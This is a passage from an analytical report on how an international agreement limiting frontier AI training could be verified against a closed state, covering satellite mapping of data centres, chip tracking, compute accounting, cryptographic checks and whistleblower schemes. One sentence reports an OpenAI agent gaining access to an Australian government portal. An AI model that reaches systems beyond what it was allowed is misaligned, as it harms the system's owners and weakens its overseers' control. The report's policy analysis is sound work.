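where IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves. They then divide this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network equipment, to get the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, the method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. Mistakes about the type of equipment can cause larger errors. The analysts once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin whose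 building was far too small to use that much.

Satellites can photograph a closed country as easily as an open one, but much of the other evidence comes from open government. American data-centre developers must apply for air-quality permits for their generators, and local authorities post many of the applications online, often with blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators announce large new customers. Epoch AI also uses thermal images from drones, which help show whether a site is running. A foreign drone over China would need Beijing's permission, much as Eisenhower's aircraft needed Khrushchev's. Satellites can also measure heat, but usually in less detail.

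A large power supply is hard to hide from above, because it needs cables and a substation. But a closed state does not have to publish who uses the electricity. If it put a 100-megawatt data centre beside an aluminium smelter, which can use several times as much power, outsiders would struggle to tell the two loads apart.

Smaller sites are easier to miss, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres under 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. Some large data centres are also inconspicuous. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a government trying to hide a data centre might accept the extra cost.

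A cheat could also split the work between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together over long distances. At that size, 100,000 chips would need 20 buildings, each using about as much power as an ordinary factory. Nobody has shown publicly how well this would work for a frontier model. But in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that splitting the work will reduce efficiency only slightly. They chose this pessimistic assumption so that their proposals will still work if it is true.

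### How much of China the map covers

The map began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. It now has 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent.

Its coverage of China is much thinner. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, counted only three Chinese sites among the 86 then on the map, and attributed this to the limits of open sources. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* that China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. Some of these are probably too small for the map, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures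 for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because information is limited.

Analysts can learn a lot about a Chinese site once they know where it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from the start of land clearing in October 2023. The analysts inferred that its first building was running by June 2025, partly from coloured streaks that spinning fans left in satellite images. They later saw water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside another building. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power.

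But Huawei was not hiding Horinger. Construction began with an official ceremony, and Epoch AI used company statements to help estimate the site's computing power and a local government notice to predict when the next building would open. A secret site would have no ceremony or notice. It might not look unusual either, since China already had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, according to Hanso (2025). Outsiders would have had 20 months to notice Horinger before it began operating, only slightly longer than the 18 months or so that American intelligence took to find the much stranger radar near Krasnoyarsk.

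Governments can probably find out more than Epoch AI, because they have better satellites and can intercept communications. The map therefore shows roughly the minimum that Washington could know. Even so, Baker and colleagues see satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Several large Chinese data-centre plans have become public before the chips were in place. Quartz reported that firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported that the AI company DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips for a site in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use them to run models for its customers rather than to train models. Neither story is evidence of a secret government project.

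### Checking declared chips

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments could begin this immediately. This would work as well in a closed society as in an open one because inspectors see the chips for themselves, but the host has to let them in.

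Chips could also report their own location. Each would hold a secret key and use it to answer messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A government that extracted the key could send the answer from somewhere else, so the chips would need better protection against tampering.

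An inspector who knows where every chip is still has to find out what the chips are doing. One approach is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a log of its work and inspectors check that too few hours are left over for a forbidden training run. To rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3 per cent of what 100,000 H100s can do in three months.

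Idle chips make this harder. Chinese computing facilities ran at 71.4 per cent of capacity in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). An inspector would have to confirm that the other 28.6 per cent was unused. Power meters could help, since a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one, but power use alone is a poor guide to what a busy chip is computing.

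Inspectors could instead restrict how chips communicate. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, but a chip answering a user's question sends out only a little text. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would have to monitor the cables but would not need to read any code.

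### Proving what a chip computed

The owner of a data centre may refuse to show inspectors its models and data, even if it is complying. Harack and colleagues describe two schemes that could avoid this problem.

One method uses confidential computing, in which a chip keeps its code and data encrypted so that even the data centre's operator cannot read them. The chip can also produce a signed record of the program it ran. Inspectors can check the signature to learn whether the program was approved, without seeing the data. But they have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. American inspectors would have little reason to trust a signature from a Huawei chip, and Chinese inspectors might suspect a back door in an Nvidia chip.

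The other scheme puts a sealed device on the network cables between chips. As data passes, the device records a cryptographic commitment, which works like a fingerprint. If *x* is the data and *r* is a random number known only to the owner, the commitment is

*c* = *H*(*x*, *r*),

where *H* is a function that turns any input into a short string. Inspectors cannot work out *x* from *c*, but the owner cannot later find different data that give the same *c*.

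Inspectors then choose some commitments at random. The owner sends the matching data to a small data centre that both sides have checked, which repeats the calculation and reports only whether the results agree. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors test *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For *f* = 0.3 per cent, about 1,000 tests give a 95 per cent chance of detection. Random checks can therefore be quite efficient if the owner has not tampered with the device or sent data around it. Both governments would have to examine the device and the shared data centre closely enough to trust them.

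Neither scheme is ready. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one type of sealed device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that states could bypass both the devices and the chips' own security features until researchers make substantial progress.

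Harack and colleagues also rate agreements to pool AI resources as already verifiable. Members of a joint project could therefore check that each had contributed the promised chips and that managers were using them as agreed. But the ban on frontier training elsewhere limits what other data centres compute, and nobody can yet verify that reliably.

Neither scheme would find undeclared chips, even if it worked perfectly. A sealed device records only the chips it is connected to, and inspectors cannot ask for a signed record from a chip they don't know exists. Manufacturers could build the security features into every chip they sell, so that hidden chips would not run without approval, but a state that makes its own chips could leave these features out.

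### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and moving chips to smaller sites doesn't reduce the number that must be accounted for. Monitors would record each chip as it left the factory, follow it to the buyer and check that it stayed there. This method depends more on openness in the countries that make and trade the chips than in the country that receives them.

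The search for smuggled Nvidia chips shows how this works in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the chips that American prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on their way to other buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It also estimated sales on the Chinese black market from the number of dealers and how much each sold. Combining the two figures, after allowing for undetected smuggling, gave the median estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025.

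That allowance is largely a guess. The researchers assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent, and based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

In one case, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. Counting the chips was enough to show that some might be missing, but not to locate them.

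Trade records can also reveal gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling is a plausible explanation. The larger figure came from China's customs service, so Chinese records can be useful even when the government does not want to help. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, also used Chinese government records to find universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips, though it identified only 56 of them. Beijing could stop publishing such records if they became embarrassing.

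### How many chips does China have?

Chinese officials publish the country's total AI computing capacity in exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, gives an earlier official total in 16-bit arithmetic. If officials still count this way, one exaflop is about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

| Date | Total reported in China (exaflops) | Approximate H100-equivalents |
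|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The first figure comes from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, the second from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), the third from Xinhua, and the last from 24 Chasa.

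Epoch AI's estimates of lawful, domestically made and smuggled chips add up to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 2.8 million. The official total is within that range but somewhat below the middle. This may be because owners of smuggled chips don't report them, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

Some press reports have exaggerated the uncertainty. *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post story from April republished by The Star, compared the official 1,882 exaflops with China's total in the Top500, a list of supercomputers. It reported that some experts saw signs of a "dark pool" of computing power. But the Top500 ranks machines by their speed at more precise arithmetic, which is much slower, and owners choose whether to enter. Most commercial AI data centres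 aren't on the list, so the comparison is not evidence that secret sites hold thousands of times more computing power.

The real uncertainty is still large enough to hide a secret project. A forecast by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, reported in Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, implies a total of about 1,370 exaflops for 2025. The official figure is about 220 exaflops higher, equivalent to 220,000 H100s. Different definitions could easily explain the gap, but it is more than twice the size of a 100,000-chip project.

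The Chinese government has better information. Its national computing platform monitors 1,129 facilities, and in September the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Beijing could give inspectors an excellent starting list, but it would control what was on that list.

### What a Chinese supply chain would change

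Training a frontier model from scratch should be easier to detect than making a biological weapon. Microbes multiply in common equipment, but making advanced chips requires a very expensive factory and specialised suppliers. Running a large stock of chips for months also takes a lot of electricity.

This advantage depends on foreign companies making most of the chips, and in China that is changing. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. It estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's sales records would not help outsiders find any of these chips that were diverted. Diverting 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 11 per cent of Huawei's output that year, and diverting 10,000, enough to run many copies of a stolen model, would take about 1 per cent.

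Foreign suppliers still provide some information about China's chips. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. Chinese factories make little of the fast memory that AI chips need, so if Huawei had to rely on them alone, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. For the next few years, a domestic supply chain would therefore make China's chips harder to track but also leave fewer to divert.

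Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work. Horinger has 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.84 at Colossus 2, xAI's newest data centre in Memphis. At those rates, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 210 megawatts with Huawei chips and 84 with the newer American ones. A secret site full of Huawei chips would therefore be easier to see from space. One full of smuggled Nvidia chips could stay under 100 megawatts, the level below which Epoch AI says its map is less reliable.

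Chinese companies are already building large systems from domestic chips. In July a Shanghai conference displayed what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) called the first Chinese-made cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* says the claim still needs technical scrutiny. If Meituan's claim is true, a Chinese project could train a large model without smuggled chips.

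Inspectors could make up for much of the lost information by counting chips as they left Chinese factories, as American inspectors did with missiles at the gate of the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. It would help to count at both the chip factories and the memory factories, because a false figure at one would have to match the figure at the other. China would have to agree to the inspections. Inspectors also could not count chips that had left before they arrived, and there will be more of these the longer governments wait to start.

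## Could people inside a closed state reveal a secret AI effort?

Inspectors cannot count chips that left the factory before inspections began, but the people who transported those chips or now run them could report them. Societal verification depends on such reports. Scientists proposed it for nuclear weapons decades before anyone suggested it for AI, and from the beginning they doubted that it would work in a closed state.

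### Inspection by the people

The physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1946 that citizens could help monitor a nuclear agreement. Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, developed the idea in *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), calling it "inspection by the people". He first estimated how much labour a secret arsenal would need. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to build and an hour of labour cost about $5 with overheads, so each missile took 400,000 hours, or 200 people working for a year. He thought 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate a large country. Building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, spread over almost every skilled trade, and a single defector could reveal the effort.

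Melman wanted disarmament treaties to make reporting violations a duty of every citizen. Inspectors would get time on radio and television to explain what a violation looks like, and would protect informants, if necessary by helping them move abroad. Citizens would write to the inspectors by ordinary post. To check for government interference, the inspectors would regularly mail themselves test letters from all over the country and see whether any went missing or arrived opened.

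A 1958 poll in six democracies asked people whether they would report someone secretly making forbidden weapons. The share who said yes ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan, and scientists and engineers were more willing than other people. But *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971) points out that the question did not say who the "someone" was. Many people may have pictured a criminal rather than their own government.

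Melman had no Soviet figures and doubted that a Soviet poll would mean much. He expected inspectors in the Soviet bloc to get little help from the public and to rely almost entirely on their own monitoring. He wrote that a government that ruled by terror might keep a programme secret even if the population resented it.

Interest in the idea faded later in the 1960s as the Cold War intensified and spy satellites gave verification a new focus (Bansak, 2012). Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, revived the idea after the Soviet Union dissolved and named it societal verification. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) accepted that technical methods with a 90 to 95 per cent chance of success were good enough for most weapons, but not for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail other states.

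Rotblat also wanted scientists to keep a register of their colleagues and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing. Missing papers had already exposed one secret project in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

Rotblat's answer to the problem of closed states is less convincing. He argued that a dictatorship like Saddam Hussein's Iraq would have to either reject the treaty, which would reveal its intentions, or sign it and accept international offices to which citizens could report. But a government could sign, let the offices open, and arrest the people who visit them.

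No treaty has yet tested the idea. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a workshop report from Princeton University, negotiators of the treaty banning nuclear weapons did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause". Private groups have become good at studying satellite images and online records. Most of these groups are in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to watch countries that their own governments already worry about.

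### Reporting schemes for AI

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. One reason to rely on people is that research can leave little other evidence. Many new methods come from experiments on a handful of chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

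Whistleblowers need a safe way to report. Scher wants some channels to be anonymous, whereas Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports because he feared hoaxes. Anonymity is most valuable where informants risk prison, but a cheating government could flood an anonymous line with false reports until nobody believed the real ones. Portnoy thought inspectors could cope with false reports, and cited the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 complaints since 1953 and dismissed about 95 per cent without asking the accused government to comment. A tip about a secret laboratory would be harder to check than most of those complaints, because the informant may know only a small part of the facts.

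Encrypted messages may not protect someone whose computer or office the government is watching. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifying side physically secure a building near the workplace, and that the state under inspection be required to send its relevant employees there regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so an outside observer could not tell who had said something.

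During the visit, employees could read the parts of their employer's declaration that cover their own work. A representative of each side would be in the room, but neither could see the employee's screen. Even employees who don't know about a violation could help reveal it this way. For example, an engineer whose team used 5,000 chips in March could report that the declaration listed only 2,000, without knowing why the other 3,000 were missing.

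A government could leave some employees off the list it gives inspectors or send impostors in their place. Inspectors could compare the list with published papers and social media, and ask interviewees questions that someone in their job should be able to answer. An impostor might also confess. Baker and colleagues admit that these safeguards may not be enough against a state that tells very few people about the effort and chooses them for their loyalty.

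The proposals also include paying informants. Scher would follow the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In 1961 Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and could recover if the information proved false. Rotblat thought people should report out of moral duty and worried that payment would encourage invented stories. Baker and colleagues would reduce that risk by paying only when inspectors can confirm the allegation independently.

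For many informants in a closed state, asylum would matter more than money. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's plan for a UN inspection service, published in the same period, promised asylum to informants and their families. Scher also includes families, since a government can punish relatives left behind. But Portnoy found it hard to see how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to leave, against the wishes of a hostile government. Someone who asked for asylum while visiting the secured building would be safe, but their children might still be at home.

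Interviews can also reveal what people meant to hide, because a group will struggle to keep a false story consistent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that interviews and whistleblower programmes are both likely to be effective. Scher suggests that an interviewed researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. In a closed state, though, that would put a government minder in the room, so some proposals would hold interviews on neutral ground.

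In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no active programme. Since people had been reluctant to talk even with no programme to hide, a refusal by itself was poor evidence of cheating.

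### Would a closed state call this treason?

A closed state could object that under these schemes a foreign body pays its citizens for secrets and then helps them flee. Intelligence services recruit agents in much the same way. The SEC is a poor precedent because it is an American agency that rewards people for reporting breaches of American law. Portnoy said the most persistent criticism of inspection by the people was that it is politically unacceptable, especially to closed societies.

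Rotblat replied that the treaty should oblige every member to make reporting violations a legal right and duty, so that an informant could not be a traitor under national law. Lewis Bohn, another early advocate, wanted to go further and make it a crime to keep a violation secret. Portnoy doubted that such laws would have much effect, because people who receive contradictory orders from their government usually do nothing. A government that has decided to break its main promise is also unlikely to respect the clause that protects informants.

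Baker and colleagues try to make the scheme look more like an audit. The two sides would agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask and what employees may reveal, and nobody would be allowed to hand over models, data or code. The government could ask its employees afterwards whether inspectors had pressed them for more. Because attendance would be compulsory, going to the building would not mark anyone as disloyal.

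The members of a joint project could also pay rewards from a common fund and apply the same rules to all their staff, including Americans. A closed state would then find it harder to present the scheme as a foreign plot, although its security service would still want to know who had received the money.

A closed state might even agree to all this. At a public meeting in September 1960, a scientist asked Khrushchev whether he would let the whole Soviet population report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev said he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". He risked little by saying so, since there was no treaty to sign and he controlled the police and the newspapers.

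Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. He cites James Schlesinger, who as director of the CIA in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. If a leader made such a declaration while running a secret project, the project's staff might wonder what the real policy was. Portnoy expected this kind of confusion to hurt morale and make cheating harder.

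The visits could help even if nobody used them to blow the whistle. If a well-known researcher stopped attending, the other members would notice within weeks and could ask where that person was. If a member stopped sending its researchers altogether after agreeing to send them, that would be much harder to explain than the Soviet Union's refusal of Open Skies in 1955, which revealed little because the Soviet Union had never promised to accept it.

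### What the public learns now

In the United States, AI employees already speak out without any treaty. More than 1,100 signed an open letter in July 2026. Signing a letter is much safer than revealing a secret, but the signatories could find one another, organise and publish their names. Since January 2026, California has also forbidden the largest AI developers to punish safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

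The companies themselves have been slower to disclose problems. Google confirmed a breach that happened during a test in May 2026 only after a newspaper reported it in September. The press exposed the breach, as one would expect in an open society, but that took about four months. In June, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and it told Canberra in September. Delays like these would matter in a joint project because a pause of the kind MacAskill proposes would last only a few months, so it could end before anyone learned of a violation.

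These were also private companies with reasons to avoid embarrassment. People working on a classified American government project could go to prison for talking to a reporter, so such a project would probably leak more slowly than the companies did.

Chinese AI workers have fewer chances to talk to outsiders. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information, an American technology news site, reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. These reports rely on unnamed sources and cover only some people in the industry, but such restrictions could make it harder for witnesses to leave. Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet programme's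 best witness, got out because his employers let him visit Paris.

An informant who stayed in China would have trouble finding a publisher. Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th out of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to any documents or data that bear on national security, which could easily include the log of a training run. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former engineer who had sold secret files to foreign agencies. The ministry also pays citizens who report spies, sometimes more than 100,000 yuan, so a colleague who overheard an informant would also have a financial reason to report them.

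Yet Chinese companies publish a great deal about their AI work, while Biopreparat never gave outsiders anything comparable. Many release the weights of their strongest models, so foreigners can test what the models can do. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on its V3 model gives the number of chips used for training and how long they ran. It also lists the contributors and marks those who have since left the company, which is close to the register that Rotblat wanted scientists to keep.

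A government could have a secret project even if its country's companies publish their research. A company can release one model and keep a better one, and a government can staff its own project with people who never worked for the company. But the papers give outsiders a baseline. If twenty regular authors stopped publishing in the same year, foreign colleagues would probably notice, as Flyorov did. They couldn't tell whether the twenty had joined a secret project or a start-up that doesn't publish, so someone would still have to ask the researchers.

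### Fewer people who know

Developing a frontier model takes far fewer people than Melman's missile programme, which needed tens of thousands. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Only 85 of those listed for GPT-4 were core contributors. The lists leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers, and the companies did not all define a contributor in the same way.

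The number of people worth watching depends on which skills count as relevant. Scher and colleagues at MIRI give a range from about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies to tens of millions of people if every software engineer is included. One member of the team gives a gut estimate that if the top 500 people stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its present rate.

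A short list helps inspectors, who could keep in touch with 500 people but not with 5 million. It also helps a cheating government, which has fewer people to vet, watch and pay. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has the same small chance *q* of revealing it in a given year. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 300 people know and *q* is 0.054 per cent, the chance of a disclosure is about 15 per cent a year. It falls to about 3 per cent with 60 people and 1.6 per cent with 30. These values are invented. In practice, *q* would probably fall too as the group shrank, because the people who remained would be the most trusted.

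AI systems could make such small teams practical. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work Claude led, so the figure doesn't mean that the company could have done without a quarter of its researchers. But the share rose quickly, and a government planning a secret project would be more interested in what it will be in two years.

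Scher thinks automation will make verification harder in some ways and easier in others. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, but inspectors can monitor them closely without raising the same legal and moral objections as monitoring people. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A cheating state could remove this training, but whoever removed it could become a witness.

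Within several years, a secret effort could plausibly need only a few dozen researchers, and perhaps sooner if it started with a copy of the joint project's model. It would also need the other people Baker and colleagues list: the officials who order a violation, the staff who buy and install equipment, the guards and the maintenance workers. If the government built a new data centre, hundreds of them might see part of it. But most would not know that it broke an agreement, just as most of the scientists working on Ferment did not know its purpose. If the government used declared chips, it would need no builders, and the inspectors might have only a handful of cluster managers to ask.

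This affects open societies too. Part of their advantage is that they have many employees who might object, and a small automated team in Virginia would have fewer such employees than a large laboratory does today.

### Putting the channels together

Melman argued that several weak methods can make a strong system because they don't all fail in the same places. The following example uses invented yearly chances of detection to show how much combining methods can help.

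| Channel | Open state | Closed state | Closed state with well-hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Insiders | 15% | 3% | 3% |
| Satellites | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Supply chain | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| At least one, in one year | 58% | 47% | 26% |
| At least one, in three years | 93% | 85% | 59% |

If the channels are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within three years is

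1 − [(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>4</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>5</sub>)]<sup>3</sup>,

where each *p* is one channel's yearly chance.

Silencing the press and most insiders lowers the chance of detection within three years by only 8 percentage points, as long as satellites and supply-chain checks work well. Silence helps a cheating state much more when its chips and data centres are well hidden from those checks. If the state in the last column had the open state's press and insiders, the chance of detection would rise from 59 to 80 per cent.

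All three totals are too high because the channels are not independent. A government that is good at silencing employees is probably also good at disguising buildings and buying chips through front companies. Detection through one channel also makes detection through the others more likely. Analysts can use an insider's tip to decide where to point a satellite, and a suspicious purchase gives a reporter someone to call. As a result, several channels tend to detect the same projects, while other projects go undetected.

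The formula also treats each year as independent, but analysts who missed a building in its first year will probably miss it in its second, since it looks the same. Suppose that half of the projects in the last column are careless, with a 50 per cent chance of detection each year, and the other half are careful, with a 2 per cent chance. The average for the first year is still 26 per cent, but the chance of detection over three years falls from 59 to about 47 per cent. Most of the projects still undetected by then are careful ones, so waiting longer would reveal few of them.

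Hiding a project from one method of detection can expose it to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre built under water to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to build one, so the government would have to bring in outside specialists who might talk. A closed state could avoid some of that risk by using its own navy.

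## Is it safer to have a closed state inside the joint project or outside it?

A state outside a joint AI project has not promised to stop training frontier models, so it can build them openly and refuse every inspection. If the members let it in, they get that promise and some means of checking it, but they may also teach a dishonest government how to run a better secret effort. Which danger is greater depends largely on the terms of entry and on what the state would lose if the others caught it cheating.

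### Three arrangements

As a full member, a closed state would pay its share, vote, send researchers to the shared laboratory, and accept the ban and inspections at home. As a conditional participant, it would accept the same ban and inspections but receive only limited benefits, such as use of the finished models over the internet. An excluded state would have no benefits from the project or obligations to it.

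| | Full membership | Conditional participation | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state promises | No frontier training outside the project | The same | Nothing |
| What others can see | Declared chips and sites, and its researchers at work | Declared chips and sites | What satellites, trade records and spies can find |
| What the state gains | Methods, trained staff, a vote, use of the models | Use of the models, some money and trade | Only what it can build, buy or steal |
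| Likely rival effort | Small and secret, with inside knowledge | Small and secret | Large and mostly open |

A closed state could run a much larger rival effort if it were excluded than if it joined and cheated in secret. According to official figures, China had AI computing capacity of roughly 2.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2026. If an excluded China put a quarter of that into one training run, it could perform about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in three months, or four-fifths of the extrapolated size of the largest run of mid-2026. A secret effort with 100,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> in the same time. The joint project could hardly pause for three months at a dangerous moment if its main competitor were free to continue.

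A state that competes openly is easier to judge, though. Chinese companies release many of their models and describe how they trained them, and a government with no ban to evade has less reason to stop them from doing so. Members of the joint project would also know that they had a competitor. A false promise from that state might lead them to slow down while its secret effort continued.

Contact with a closed state can be informative. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials believe safety talks give Washington insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably learn about America's too.

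### What MacAskill would offer China

William MacAskill's proposal for Forethought leaves China out of the nine founders, all of them democracies, because he presumes that the United States would not accept China. But he also leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in making chips, to improve the chances that China will join later.

China would have little power as a later member. The founders would own 67 per cent of the project and vote in proportion, giving them just over the two-thirds majority needed for major decisions such as releasing model weights. If they agreed, China could not block them. The founders would also hold all the data centres, the pieces of the encrypted weights and the kill switches. MacAskill meant the last two to restrain the United States, but they would also prevent a Chinese member from taking the model.

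Countries could also stay out and remain "in good standing" by agreeing to stop training frontier models. In return, they would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. Countries that kept training would lose AI-related trade. MacAskill intends this conditional participation as the enforcement mechanism for states that don't want to join.

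The equity would be a weak incentive for China. The plan divides 5 per cent equally among countries in good standing and another 5 per cent by population. If every country qualified, China would get just under 1 per cent of the project. The use of the models and the trade would probably each be worth much more to it.

MacAskill prefers a democratic coalition partly because each member would demand checks on the others and he thinks democracies are more likely to reflect and compromise on how to use superintelligence. He acknowledges that such a project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. His distinction between members and countries in good standing doesn't make verification easier, because both make the same promise and either could hide chips.

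### The case for keeping China out

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should deny China advanced AI instead of negotiating over it. They wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that published Susan Koch's case against trusting authoritarian governments. They believe Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will make American companies comply, and because it is behind in models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They put the chance that a treaty would really limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

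The second reason applies even if China doesn't cheat. A country that is behind benefits from a pause because it gives up less by pausing than the countries ahead of it do. But it also has more to gain from using the joint project's models, so it has more to lose if the members cut it off.

Dodge and Hochberg also call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein, and an inventory would look the same in each case. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it. This is a reason to check the section's facts, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

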